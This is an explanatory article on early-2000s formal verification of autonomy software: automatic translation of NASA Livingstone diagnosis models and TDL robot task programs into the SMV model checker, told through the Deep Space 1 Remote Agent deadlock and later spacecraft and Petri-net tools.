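# Reid Simmons, Charles Pecheur and Grama Srinivasan on formally verifying autonomous robot software

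## Why autonomous robots are hard to test, and what model checking offers

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish that a program or design has a stated property. *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, an October 2000 paper by Reid Simmons, Charles Pecheur and Grama Srinivasan, describes two tools for applying it to autonomy software. Such software lets a robot or spacecraft choose its own actions, including in situations its designers did not list. Simmons worked at Carnegie Mellon University, Pecheur at RIACS, a computer science institute at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Srinivasan at Wipro Technologies in Bangalore. NASA grants paid for part of the work.

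The tools rely on model checking, an automatic search of every state that a finite model can reach, to see whether a stated property always holds. Chip designers already used the technique widely. Simmons and his co-authors hoped that robotics engineers would also come to run a model checker early in development, as routinely as they rely on a compiler to check syntax, and so leave fewer bugs for testing to find. Each tool therefore takes software in a language that engineers already use and translates it into a model for SMV, a model checker from Carnegie Mellon. One translates the fault-diagnosis models of NASA's Livingstone system, and the other translates robot task programs written in Simmons's Task Description Language (TDL).

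### A deadlock on Deep Space 1

Testers usually check a program by feeding it sequences of inputs and comparing the outputs with what they expected. In *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, Pecheur (2000) explained why this works poorly for autonomy software. Ground controllers steer a conventional spacecraft by sending it commands, so a tester can connect to the command channel and try each sequence in turn. An autonomous spacecraft makes these control decisions on board, where testers have less access. Its software must also be able to respond to any combination of events that might occur, whereas human experts used to choose the response at the time. Several parts of the software also run at once, so the same inputs can lead to different behaviour depending on which part runs first, and a test that passed once can fail when repeated simply because the timing changed.

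A fault of this last kind affected the Mars Pathfinder mission in July 1997, when infrequent, unexplained computer resets caused it to lose science data. In *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, Lowry attributed the resets to concurrent processes that blocked one another in an unforeseen order. It was later judged that black-box testing could not have exposed the fault.

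The Remote Agent, which NASA's Ames and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built to control the Deep Space 1 probe, is a more thoroughly documented case. The software had a planner, which turned goals into a plan; an executive, which turned the plan into commands, ordered them in time and handled failures; and Livingstone, which diagnosed faults. It took charge of the probe on 17 May 1999. In *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, JPL announced this as the first time that artificial intelligence software had primary command of a spacecraft.

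Before the flight, the team tested the Remote Agent on hundreds of variations of a few baseline scenarios, as Nayak, Bernard and colleagues describe in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. Most of these tests ran on cheap simulators, because one of the realistic testbeds allowed only ten tests in four weeks. The flight experiment began just after eleven on a Monday morning, Pacific time. By about seven the next morning, the controllers could see that the Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine when it should have. The spacecraft was healthy, but its executive was in a deadlock, a state in which tasks wait for one another and none can proceed. According to Havelund, Lowry and colleagues in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, more than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed the fault.

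The fault lay in a few lines of Lisp. Two threads of the executive, A and B, woke each other by signalling events. To keep A from sleeping through a signal, the software held a counter that rose by one whenever B signalled, and A stored the value it had last seen. The failure then ran as follows:

1. A compares its stored value with the counter. They match, so no new event has arrived, and A's next instruction is to go to sleep until one does.
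2. Before A executes that instruction, the scheduler switches to B. B signals the event and the counter rises, but A is not yet asleep, so the signal wakes nothing.
3. A resumes where it left off. The comparison is already behind it, and it goes to sleep.
4. B now waits for a signal that A sends only after waking, and A waits for a signal from B.

Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which thread acts first. The gap between the comparison and the sleep is tiny, and B's signal had never arrived during it in thousands of runs on the ground. The fix is to put both steps in a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler may not interrupt. The team wrote such a patch within a day or so. The mission's managers thought it hadn't been tested enough to send up, and the Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives without it on the Friday.

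### The two SPIN studies, and what the modelling cost

A group at NASA Ames had already encountered this error in April and May 1997, when it used SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs, to analyse the part of the executive that manages locks. A task that needs a condition to hold aboard the craft, such as a camera being on, first locks that condition so that no other task can undo it. A background process, the daemon, compares the locks with the state of the spacecraft and interrupts tasks whose conditions have failed. The group specified that every task should release its locks before it ends, and that whenever a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it should stop.

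They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp by hand to a 500-line model in SPIN's input language, with only a few tasks and conditions. SPIN found five errors. One violated the rule about releasing locks, and another was a minor inefficiency that made some code run twice. The other three violated the rule about failed conditions. In one of these, a daemon checked its event counters, found nothing new, and went to sleep just after a change had arrived. The executive's programmers said that testing would probably not have found the five errors.

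The same pattern still flew two years later because the code that failed in flight did not exist in 1997. Programmers wrote it afterwards, in a part of the executive that the group had not examined. The group's job had been to evaluate a technique, and it had no mandate or staff to verify the whole executive.

After the flight failure, Ames researchers spent a weekend trying to find the bug without help from the people who had debugged it. One team read the source code and picked out some 700 suspicious lines. A second team, which did not know where the suspected error lay, modelled those lines in Java and ran Java PathFinder, an Ames tool that translates Java for SPIN. By Sunday they had found the deadlock. The search was not completely blind, because members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, as Havelund and colleagues acknowledge, but model checking proved that the suspicion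 was correct.

In the 1997 study, SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and each run took between half a second and 20 seconds. Most of the work was in building the model, which took about 12 person-weeks spread over six calendar weeks, compared with about one week for checking. Pecheur gives 1.5 work-months for the modelling, a figure that may reflect calendar time and not the number of people. He thought the work would be hard to reduce because outside experts struggled to understand the executive well enough to shrink it, while its own programmers would have had a hard time learning SPIN and tuning a model to a manageable size.

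Neither study used the tools of Simmons and his co-authors, and the Remote Agent deadlock is not one of their results. But the work needed to find it shows why they want translation to be automatic. If a week of checking requires 12 person-weeks of preparation, nobody will run a model checker as casually as a compiler.

### States, searches and formulas

A model checker treats a system as a collection of states and transitions. A state is a complete snapshot of the system. For the two threads above, it would record which instruction each has reached, whether each is asleep, and the values of the counters. A transition is one permitted step from one state to another. When either thread could run next, the state has two outgoing transitions and the checker follows both, whereas a test follows only the order the scheduler happens to produce.

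The simplest search starts from the initial states, follows every transition, and records the states it has visited so that it explores each only once. If it finds a violation, it reports a counterexample, the sequence of states that shows how the property fails. The four numbered steps above are in effect a counterexample. If the search runs out of new states without finding a violation, the property holds in every possible run of the model. Theorem proving, the main alternative, can handle systems of unbounded size, but an expert has to guide the proof.

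The number of states must be finite. A counter that rises forever produces infinitely many, so the Ames researchers made the counter in their Java model go 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. Such shortcuts can lose information. In that model, three signals in quick succession look the same as none.

A finite model can still be too large to check. Ten components with four possible conditions each have 4<sup>10</sup> combinations, about a million, and twenty have about a trillion. This exponential growth, called state explosion, is the main limit on model checking. Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues (2025) were still analysing how well the method scales for spacecraft designs a quarter of a century after Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan's paper.

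SPIN is an explicit-state checker, which generates and stores states one at a time. SMV is symbolic and handles whole sets of states at once by representing them as logical formulas. For example, the formula "the heater is on" covers every state in which the heater is on, whatever the rest of the system is doing. SMV stores these formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions where each answer leads to another question or to a final true or false. It stores identical parts of a graph only once, which often keeps the diagram small even when the set of states is enormous.

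SMV computes the next set of states in one operation from the diagram for the current set and the diagram for the transitions. In one Ames experiment, researchers translated a small planning model of a robot by hand for three checkers. SMV took 0.05 seconds, while SPIN and Murphi, an explicit-state checker from Stanford, took about 30 seconds. Pecheur attributed part of the difference to planning models being so loose that a great many states are reachable at any moment. The explicit-state checkers had to list all of those states, while SMV could cover them with fairly short formulas. For other systems, the diagrams grow so large that SMV loses this advantage.

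Users write properties for SMV in Computation Tree Logic (CTL), named for the tree of possible futures that branches from a state. Each basic operator has two letters. The first is A for all futures or E for at least one. The second is G for every state along the way, F for some state sooner or later, or X for the next state.

| Form | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AG p | p holds in every reachable state | Two tasks never use the camera at the same time |
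| EF p | Some future leads to a state where p holds | The robot can get back to its charger |
| AF p | Every future leads to a state where p holds | The task finishes, whatever happens |
| AX p | p holds in every state that can come next | The wheels are at rest after the next step |

The readings start from the initial state, and the forms can be combined. The 1997 rule about failed conditions becomes AG (condition broken → AF dependent tasks stopped), which means that at any time, if a condition breaks, the tasks that depend on it eventually stop on every future. The difference between EF and AF matters in practice, because a robot that can get back to its charger (EF) may not do so on every future (AF). One path to a bad state is enough to show that an AG property fails, whereas an EF property fails only if every path misses the target, which no single path can show.

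### Three verification problems

Simmons and colleagues believed that verifying large systems written in general-purpose programming languages was beyond the state of the art in 2000. They thought the special-purpose languages used in many autonomous systems offered a way around this. The Remote Agent had one for each of its three main parts. Such languages are more abstract and more restricted, which generally makes programs written in them easier to verify. Pecheur makes a stronger case for the models used by reasoning engines such as Livingstone. The hard part of preparing ordinary code for a model checker is deciding which details to leave out, and software could not yet do that reliably. An engineer who writes a high-level model has already left out most of those details, so a direct translation may be small enough to check.

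Simmons and colleagues distinguish three verification problems for programs written in a special-purpose language. The first is whether the interpreter or compiler that runs the language is correct. The second is internal correctness, which means that the program is free of faults, such as deadlock, that can be found by examining the program alone. The third is external correctness, which means that the program, acting in its environment, meets the requirements of the whole system. Their tools address only internal correctness.

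Simmons and his co-authors left out the interpreter because its designers can verify it once, after which engineers can trust it as programmers trust a compiler. This division of labour makes economic sense. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, recommend formal methods for the Remote Agent's reasoning engines because many missions can share the cost. But they also report that their tests concentrated on the spacecraft models and exercised the engines only as a side effect, and they treat the flight deadlock as a gap in the validation of the engines. On their account, the failure that best illustrates the need for model checking belongs to a problem that Simmons and his co-authors set aside.

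Ron Garret, who designed the executive's language, remembers it differently. In 2022 he said on the programming podcast CoRecursive that the language prevented such deadlocks as long as programmers used only its own constructs, but that one programmer had called a lower-level Lisp function instead. He was speaking from memory more than twenty years later, and some of his details conflict with the reports from 1999. But if he is right about the call, a translator that covered only the language's constructs would also have missed the bug.

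Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan considered external correctness very important, but left it out because they lacked a method for it. A task program can be free of deadlock and still drive a robot into a wall, and a checker needs a model of the wall, the wheels and the sensors to detect that in advance. They wrote that modelling the environment was very complex and "not at all well understood at this point".

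## Translating fault-diagnosis models, and the bugs this found

Livingstone diagnoses a device by comparing its behaviour with a model that engineers write in MPL, a language with a Lisp-like syntax. The model describes the device as a collection of components such as tanks, valves and sensors. Each component has normal and faulty modes. In *From Livingstone to SMV*, Pecheur and Simmons (2000) give the example of a valve that can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. For each mode, the model lists what must be true while the component is in it (a closed valve has no flow) and which commands move the component to another mode. Variables take only a few named values, which keeps the number of states finite. The flow through the valve, for instance, is off, low, nominal or high.

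While the device runs, Livingstone repeats a cycle:

1. It follows the commands that go to the device and uses the model to predict which mode each component is now in.
2. It compares the readings that this prediction implies with what the sensors report.
3. If they disagree, it searches for the likeliest combination of modes that fits the sensor reports.

If the executive commands a closed valve to open and the flow sensor still reads "off", the valve may be stuck closed, or it may have opened and the sensor may be broken. Livingstone uses the failure probabilities in the model to choose between these explanations. A second module then looks for commands that will bring the device to a desired configuration.

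A mistake in the model can therefore lead a sound engine to a wrong diagnosis. The translator leaves out the engine and treats the model alone as the program to be checked. Pecheur (2001) explained in *Symbolic Model Checking of Domain Models for Autonomous Spacecrafts* that size was one reason for this. Livingstone keeps a history, so if a device has 10<sup>55</sup> states, a checker that included the engine would have to handle that number multiplied by itself for every state the engine remembers.

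### A switch in MPL and in SMV

Simmons and colleagues illustrate the translation with a switch that has an indicator lamp. The switch has three modes (on, off and broken) and starts in off. At each step it receives an "on" command, an "off" command or no command. In the code, "on" turns the switch on and "off" turns it off, but the paper's prose describes the effect of "off" incorrectly. The lamp is lit when the switch is on and dark when it is off. A broken switch stays broken, and its lamp may be lit or dark.

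MPL has no explicit variable for the mode, so the translator adds one. The rest is nearly line for line. In slightly simplified notation, three of the resulting SMV statements are:

```
INIT   mode = off
TRANS  (mode = off & command = on) -> next(mode) in {on, broken}
INVAR  mode = on -> lamp = on
```

INIT fixes the starting mode. A TRANS statement comes from a guarded transition, a rule that applies only when its condition, the guard, is true. Under this one, if the switch is off and the command is "on", the next mode must be on or broken. The engineer's rule includes only on, but the translator adds broken because Livingstone assumes any component may fail at any moment. An INVAR statement comes from a constraint on a mode and must hold in every state.

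Three modes, three commands and two lamp values give 18 combinations. The two INVAR statements rule out a dark lamp on a switch that is on and a lit lamp on one that is off. Each exclusion removes three combinations, one per command, and leaves 12 states:

| Mode | Lamp | Command | States | Possible next modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | dark | on | 1 | on, broken |
| off | dark | off or none | 2 | off, broken |
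| on | lit | off | 1 | off, broken |
| on | lit | on or none | 2 | on, broken |
| broken | lit or dark | any | 6 | broken |

Nothing in the model determines the command, so SMV tries all three at every step.

The property EF (mode = on) holds, meaning that the switch can reach the on mode. If the first command is "on", the next mode can be on. Otherwise, the switch can stay off for one step and then receive "on".

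An "on" command does not always turn the switch on, because the switch may break at any moment. The CTL requirement that it always do so, AG (command = on → AX mode = on), therefore fails. In the shortest counterexample, the switch is off and receives "on" in the first state and is broken in the second. A weaker requirement holds: if a working switch receives "on", its next mode is either on or broken.

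The property that a broken switch can recover, AG (mode = broken → EF mode ≠ broken), also fails. SMV can again show the switch going from off to broken, but that trace doesn't show why the switch can't recover. To see that, the engineer has to look at the model, where broken is followed only by broken. This is a bug if someone can reset the real switch, because the model then lacks a transition.

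Names were harder to translate than logic. In MPL, an engineer can refer to a variable anywhere as "flow of valve-1", but SMV requires its full address, such as ispp.inlet.valve-1.flow. The translator traverses the module tree from the top to build a lexicon that pairs each MPL name with its SMV address. It uses the same lexicon in reverse to translate counterexamples back into MPL terms.

### Ready-made checks and rough probabilities

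Engineers can write CTL properties inside the MPL file, in MPL's own style. CTL is easy to get wrong, however, so the translator can also generate the formulas for three common checks:

- Consistency: in each mode, no two guards are true at the same time.
- Completeness: in each mode, at least one guard is true.
- Reachability: some sequence of steps leads from the start to the mode.

The switch passes the first two automatically because each of its working modes has one specific rule and an "otherwise" rule for everything else. If an engineer had given the off mode the rules "if the command is on, go to on" and "if the command is not off, stay off", both guards would be true when the command is "on". The next mode in SMV would have to be in both {on, broken} and {off, broken}, and only broken is, so the model would describe a switch that breaks whenever someone turns it on. A search for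 deadlocks would miss the mistake because the switch always has a next state. Pecheur and Simmons considered deadlock checks pointless for models in which components can fail spontaneously.

Gaps between guards cause the opposite problem. If the engineer had covered only the commands "on" and "off", no TRANS statement would restrict the SMV switch when there was no command, and it could turn on by itself.

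SMV gives a common fault and a very unlikely combination of five faults equal weight, so a recovery property may fail because of an event that nobody expects. As a rough remedy, the translator replaces each failure probability with its order of magnitude, so that 0.01 becomes 2 and 0.001 becomes 3, and adds these numbers when several components have failed. An engineer can then require recovery only from failures whose total is below 3, meaning those likelier than about one in a thousand. Two faults with a probability of 0.01 each add up to 4, so that combination is excluded. Adding the orders amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which is correct only if the faults are independent. Pecheur and Simmons accepted that the method is approximate and no substitute for a precise calculation.

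### Finding the cause in a counterexample

The broken switch is easy to diagnose because its model fits on half a page. In Pecheur's largest model of a propellant plant, a single state took 530 bits. A counterexample lists such states without marking which values or which step caused the violation. Simmons and colleagues compared counterexamples to symptoms and described finding the cause as a diagnosis problem.

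They were trying two remedies. The first was to convert a counterexample into the log format used for real runs, so that they could replay it in existing visualization tools as if the system had actually run that way.

The other was a truth maintenance system, a program that records which facts and rules each of its conclusions rests on. It took the counterexample and the SMV model and worked out the consequences. If one constraint implied that a pump had power and another that it had none, the program would use its records to trace the contradiction back to both constraints and print them as a tree of reasons, showing the engineer where to look.

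In 2000 there were no results to report for either remedy. Nelson and Pecheur, in *Formal Verification for a Next-Generation Space Shuttle*, later described the Livingstone Model Verifier, a graphical tool that ran the translator and SMV behind one interface and displayed the traces. They intended it for ordinary engineers, to avoid the cost of hiring specialists. Their list of improvements includes better visualization but not tracing of causes. In 2003, Cavada and Pecheur, in *Practical Formal Verification of Diagnosability of Large Models via Symbolic Model Checking*, still warned that interpreting a trace might take considerable expertise in the system being modeled.

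### Bugs in a spacecraft, two robots and a propellant plant

The Deep Space 1 model was several thousand lines of MPL. Simmons and colleagues translated it automatically and checked whether its transitions were consistent and complete and whether every mode was reachable. They found several bugs, which they called minor but did not list, in models that had already been through extensive conventional testing.

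The models of the locomotion systems of two mobile robots, one indoor and one outdoor, had received much less testing, and the bugs in them were significant. Some guards contradicted each other, some modes had no applicable transition for certain situations, and some constraints on variables could not all be true at once. A robot could never enter some modes, either because a guard could never become true, because the mode's own constraints conflicted, or because a mode of one component was incompatible with every mode of another. An unreachable fault mode is a serious defect because Livingstone could never diagnose that fault.

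This contrast fits the hope that model checking is most useful early in development, before testing has removed the obvious mistakes. The evidence is weak, though, because Simmons and his co-authors gave no bug counts and did not report how long testers would have needed to find the same errors.

The longest trial took place at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, where engineers were developing a Livingstone model of a plant to make rocket propellant on Mars. The plant would combine carbon dioxide from the atmosphere with hydrogen to produce methane and oxygen. Kennedy's developers ran the translator and checked that the plant could reach normal operation and recover from failures. According to Pecheur and Simmons, the work exposed a mistake in how the model represented flow. Pecheur recalled in *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* that the developer in charge faced a steep learning curve.

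The Kennedy work also produced a new reusable check, which *Model-Based Validation of Intelligence* (2001) describes as testing whether variables depend on each other correctly. Pecheur's slides show how to express a check of this kind. To test whether a valve's position determines the flow, the engineer adds two constants, one for a position and one for a flow, and leaves their values open. The property is that if this position ever occurs with this flow, it always occurs with this flow. A violation consists of two runs with the same position and different flows, but SMV reports only one, so the engineer must fill in its values by hand and run the checker again to get the other.

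### Why 10<sup>55</sup> states were manageable

An early version of the plant model had 10<sup>17</sup> states, and SMV checked it in under a minute. Checking still took less than a minute at 10<sup>50</sup> states, once SMV had reordered the variables in its decision diagrams. The full model had about 7 × 10<sup>55</sup> reachable states. Ordinary SMV ran out of memory on it, but a modified version confirmed in 29 seconds that all 163 component modes were reachable.

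The amount of computation a symbolic search needs depends on the number of variables and the complexity of the formulas that connect them, and only indirectly on the number of states. Livingstone models contain many constraints that make one variable a copy or a function of others, such as when the outflow of one pipe is the inflow of the next. The modified SMV found these constraints and replaced the variables with their formulas, which cut the number of yes-or-no variables in the diagrams from 588 to 379.

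It also helped that every state of the plant lay within three transitions of the start, so SMV needed only a few rounds to collect them all. In the smaller switch model, the three off states are possible starting points, and the other nine states are one transition away. Valves and tanks are passive, and a model of them imposes hardly any order on events. Any command can arrive and any component can fail at any time, so each step can lead to an enormous number of new states, but a few steps are enough to reach them all.

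The processes in ordinary concurrent software each run a long sequence of instructions, and some of the software's states appear only after thousands of steps. Such software also contains far more detail than an engineer puts into a Livingstone model. The figure of 10<sup>55</sup> is therefore no guide to how large a program SMV could check.

Even a Livingstone model could be practical to check with one version of SMV but not another. Cavada and Pecheur tried a model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle. The modified SMV built the model's diagrams in 10 seconds. NuSMV, a newer and generally faster rewrite of SMV that lacked the substitution, had not finished when it reached the 24-hour limit.

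### Translators in spacecraft design today

Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues built a modern counterpart at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), described in *Model Checking of Spacecraft Operational Designs*. Engineers there design spacecraft in a program called Virtual Satellite, where they can draw each component's modes as a state machine and specify which combinations are forbidden or required. An add-on translates the drawing for SPIN, NuSMV (the successor to SMV) and two other model checkers. It also generates the properties to check, so engineers don't need to write CTL. These properties require that every mode can be reached and that the component can always move from each mode to any of the modes that follow it.

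While building a test model of a satellite, the DLR researchers found several deadlocks that they had not noticed in the diagrams. Some came from drawing mistakes, but others were real design errors, where unnecessary constraints left a component with no permitted move. The smallest version of the model had nine state machines, and the checkers returned results on it almost instantly.

They then enlarged the model to 254 state machines and 5.9 × 10<sup>78</sup> states. Translating it for NuSMV took 1.3 seconds and analyzing it took 50 seconds, as long as the machines influenced each other only through constraints. When the machines also exchanged messages that could wait in a queue, even the best checker could handle only 26 to 37 machines, depending on queue length, because the queues multiplied the states and filled the available memory.

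This is fast enough for DLR's design sessions, which last about four hours. Chrszon and colleagues conclude that a team could use the add-on without a verification expert, but they have not yet shown a team doing so. They built and checked the satellite model themselves, whereas at Kennedy the plant's own developers ran the translator. In the earlier spacecraft projects that Chrszon and colleagues reviewed, formal verification experts did the modelling, and few teams reported checking the design during development.

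## Translating robot task programs, and where the translator stops

Unlike a Livingstone model, which describes how a device behaves, a TDL program describes what a robot should do and in what order. TDL adds constructs to C++ for splitting tasks into subtasks, ordering them, monitoring them and handling failures. A compiler turns the program into plain C++. About a dozen robot and autonomous-system projects, including several NASA rovers, had used TDL by 2005, according to *Survey of Command Execution Systems for NASA Spacecraft and Robots* (Verma, Jónsson and colleagues, 2005).

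### Task trees

López, Santana-Alonso and Díaz-Cacho Medina (2019), in *Formal Verification for Task Description Languages. A Petri Net Approach*, give a short TDL program for a hotel robot that delivers newspapers. In simplified notation, it reads:

```
Goal deliverNewspaper() {
  spawn init_all();
  while (another room is on the list) {
    spawn goTo(room)     after the previous task has finished;
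    spawn speak()        after goTo has finished;
    spawn hand_over()    after goTo has finished;
  }
}
```

Each `spawn` adds a child to a task tree. A goal such as `goTo` can spawn children of its own, while the commands at the bottom of the tree make the robot act. A parent does not wait for its children, so tasks run in parallel unless the programmer adds a constraint. Here, the robot reaches the room first, then speaks while it hands over the paper.

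The tree grows while the robot runs. The program above creates eight tasks with two guests on the list and eleven with three, not counting any that goTo spawns. A verification tool has to account for every tree the program could build, not just the one built during a test run.

### Three aspects of a task

Simmons and colleagues modelled three aspects of each task. Handling means running the task's own C++ code. Expansion means handling all the tasks in its subtree that have children, and execution means handling those without children. For deliverNewspaper, handling ends when the loop has spawned its last task, expansion ends when every goTo has spawned its own subtasks, and execution ends when the last guest has a newspaper. Because TDL treats these separately, a programmer can let a robot plan its second delivery while still making the first.

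Each aspect is disabled (it may not start yet), enabled (it may start), active or completed. Three aspects with four values each give 64 combinations, of which the paper's diagram of a single task allows 19:

| Expansion | Handling | Execution | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| disabled | disabled | disabled or enabled | 2 |
| enabled | disabled, enabled or active | disabled or enabled | 6 |
| enabled | completed | disabled | 1 |
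| active | active or completed | disabled, enabled or active | 6 |
| completed | completed | any of the four | 4 |

The table reflects constraints within a task. For example, a task's handling cannot become enabled until its expansion is enabled, and its execution cannot be completed until its expansion and handling are completed.

Other constraints link a task to its parent, children and siblings. A child's execution cannot become active until its parent's execution is enabled, and a parent cannot complete its execution until all its children have completed theirs. The programmer chooses the constraints between siblings, for example that one task must follow another or that one becomes enabled when another becomes active.

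The TDL compiler has an option to output only the task structure and these constraints. The translator starts from that output, so the robot's calculations and motor commands never reach SMV. Each task becomes an SMV module with one variable per aspect, and the module for a task with children also contains the constraints among the parent and its children.

Simmons and his co-authors built synchronous versions of these models, in which all the tasks take a step together, and asynchronous versions, in which the tasks move one at a time and SMV explores every order. The asynchronous models were simpler but tended to take longer to check.

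### Two tasks and one camera

SMV can check these models for deadlock, liveness (whether something that should happen eventually does) and resource conflicts. To rule out a conflict, the engineer requires that two tasks needing the same resource never have active handling at the same time.

An invented example shows why one of these checks is not enough. Suppose a robot has a single camera and two tasks that need it: photo, which takes a picture of a door sign, and track, which follows a person. Neither has subtasks, so it is enough to look at their handling. The engineer writes two CTL properties:

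- No conflict: AG ¬(photo = active ∧ track = active)
- No deadlock: AG EF (photo = completed ∧ track = completed)

The second formula means that from every state the robot can reach, some future leads to both tasks being completed. The results depend on how the programmer orders the tasks:

| Ordering | No conflict | No deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| In parallel | fails | holds |
| track waits for photo | holds | holds |
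| Each waits for the other | holds | fails |

If the two tasks run in parallel, both start out enabled. Each can be enabled, active or completed, so there are nine combinations, and in one of them both tasks are using the camera. In an asynchronous model, a counterexample takes two steps: photo becomes active, and then track does. If track has to wait for photo, it stays disabled until photo is completed, so the conflict is no longer reachable.

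If each task waits for the other, both stay disabled forever. The conflict check still passes, because neither task ever uses the camera.

A stricter property, AF (photo = completed ∧ track = completed), requires both tasks to finish in every possible future. The four values don't force an active task to end, so SMV could report a future in which photo stays active forever. Simmons and colleagues used fairness constraints to limit SMV to runs in which handling takes a finite, though arbitrarily long, time. The stricter property holds for the parallel and serial versions under this assumption, provided that an enabled task eventually starts. But the assumption also prevents SMV from detecting a real kind of failure, since a robot may wait forever for a guest who never opens the door.

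Engineers had to write these properties directly in CTL. The TDL translator had no equivalent of the ready-made checks for Livingstone models, although its developers were designing TDL extensions for this purpose.

### Loops, clocks and the paper's own sample program

The translator could handle tasks that a program spawns only under some condition, and ordering constraints such as "the expansion of task A precedes task B". It could not handle four other features of TDL:

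- loops that spawn tasks
- tasks that spawn themselves, directly or through others (recursion)
- constraints in clock time, such as starting a task in 10 seconds
- one task terminating another, along with all its subtasks.

It also ignored exception handling, which is one of the main reasons to have an executive at all.

The newspaper program spawns tasks in a loop, so the translator could not have processed it. The same is true of GroupDeploy, the sample program Simmons and colleagues print to illustrate TDL. It sends a group of robots to the first of a series of locations, then all but one of them to the second, and so on, until each location has one robot. One loop runs these phases in series, and another loop inside it sends out the robots for each phase in parallel.

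An engineer could avoid the loops by writing out every task for a fixed number of robots. Three robots would need one top-level task, three phases and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 deployments, or 10 tasks. At 19 combinations per task, this gives at most 19<sup>10</sup>, or about 6.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>, combined states before the constraints between tasks rule some out. Ten robots would need 66 tasks, and the maximum would rise to roughly 10<sup>84</sup>.

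A check of three robots also doesn't prove anything about four. Simmons and colleagues considered checking each possible number of iterations, but expected a severe combinatorial explosion. Another option was to replace the loop with invariants, statements that stay true however often it repeats. They could have modeled clock time by dividing it into ticks and adding a global clock, but this typically makes the state space far too large.

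The TDL tool was much less proven than the Livingstone translator. Simmons and his co-authors had tried it only on several small examples, not on any real application. The examples helped them make the models faster to check, which mattered because SMV took up most of the total running time. They did not report finding any bugs in an actual robot program.

### A second translator, for Petri nets

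Nineteen years later, López and colleagues translated TDL into Petri nets, acknowledging Simmons's support in the first stage of their work. Petri nets are diagrams of places and transitions. A place can hold a token, and a transition fires when every place leading into it holds one. It then removes those tokens and puts one in each place it leads to. In their translation, a token in the goTo place means goTo is running, and the transition after it fires when goTo ends. To make speak wait for goTo, the translator adds a place that receives a token only when goTo has finished.

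This translator handles loops and recursion, as long as each iteration finishes before the next begins. It can translate the newspaper program but still not GroupDeploy, whose inner loop starts several deployments at once. López and colleagues looked at TDL software from several projects and concluded that very few programmers used the features they had left out.

They also gave up some features of the SMV translator. They modelled only the execution of a task, not its handling or expansion, and engineers could not write their own properties. Instead, the tool checks whether a task can still end from every state it can reach, much like the AG EF formula above. It ignores the conditions on loops and branches, so a loop whose exit condition can never become true passes the check.

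The word "liveness" also has a different meaning for Petri nets. For Simmons and colleagues, a task that eventually finishes can satisfy a liveness property. A Petri net is live only if every transition can always fire again, so a task that ends is never live, though a patrol that repeats forever can be.

López and colleagues showed two deadlocks. In centerOnDoor, a task that lines the robot up with a doorway, the constraints between turning and moving closer blocked each other after the robot looked for the door. For the second deadlock, they rewrote goTo so that navigation waited for a task that only one branch of an "if" would start. If the program took the other branch, navigation would wait forever. The tool reported the shortest route to each deadlock, as transitions in the net and as tasks in the TDL program.

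By default, TDL detects a deadlock while the program is running and removes a constraint to escape it. The robot keeps going, but its actions may differ considerably from what the programmer intended. If TDL removed one of the two waits in the camera example, photo and track would run one after the other, in an order nobody had chosen. This makes the check more useful, because a tester watching the robot might see only an odd sequence of actions and not suspect a deadlock.

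López and colleagues tried the tool on a larger program by writing a TDL version of BellBot, a hotel assistant whose original software used another system. They tested the robot in a university building, with offices as guest rooms and a laboratory as the bar. Most of the problems the tool found came from constraints between tasks at different levels of the tree, but López and colleagues did not count the problems. BellBot is a more realistic trial than anything reported for the SMV translator, though the same researchers wrote both the program and the tool.

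Analysis time rose steeply with the size of the net. In a series of nets with many parallel branches, one with 33 places and 29 transitions took 35 seconds to analyse. Another with 39 places and 34 transitions took about 43 minutes, and the analysis covered 233,285 nodes. That is slow even for an explicit search, since SPIN had taken only seconds on a Remote Agent model of similar size. López and colleagues reduced the analysis time by giving each task its own small net. One of BellBot's main tasks needed 11 nets, and merging them into one made the analysis much slower.

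### A language designed with checking in mind

Both translators were hard to build partly because TDL programs are C++ programs, which can run almost any computation before selecting a task to spawn. In 2005, Simmons and researchers from NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL were designing a more restricted language, the Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL). Estlin, Jónsson and colleagues explain in *Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL)* (2006) that the language's simple, uniform syntax was meant to make plans easier to validate and test.

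A PLEXIL plan is itself a tree of nodes, whereas TDL code builds its trees as it runs. The nodes at the bottom send commands or assign values to variables, and conditions determine when each node starts, ends or repeats. In one sample plan, a rover drives until it sees its target or time runs out. It then takes a picture, using its panoramic camera if it has found the target and its navigation camera otherwise. Another node turns on a heater whenever the temperature drops below zero. A plan always behaves the same way given the same sequence of measurements.

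Later researchers gave PLEXIL a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what every plan does. Rocha, Cadavid and colleagues (2012), in *A Formal Interactive Verification Environment for the Plan Execution Interchange Language*, illustrate it with two nodes that swap the values of x and y. One node assigns y to x, the other assigns x to y, and under the semantics, both assignments happen at the same time. If x is 1 and y is 2, their sum stays at 3. If one node acted first, both variables would end up equal and the sum would change.

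Researchers used a theorem prover to show that the language's semantics is deterministic. Simmons and colleagues had set aside the question of whether the interpreter itself is correct in 2000. The proof only partly settles that question, because it covers the definition of the language and not the program that runs plans aboard a spacecraft.

Rocha and colleagues also built a graphical tool that runs the semantics directly and model-checks plans, which avoids the need for a separate translator that might not match the language. One click checks all of a plan's invariants, the conditions that must stay true while a node runs. Engineers can script inputs from the outside world as fixed or random values. Since plans are deterministic, a fixed script produces only one run, so the choice of scripts matters a great deal. Whalen (2014) noted that the model checker generated from the semantics had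 been used on small plans, and the TDL translator had got no further.

### Behaviour trees in 2025 and 2026

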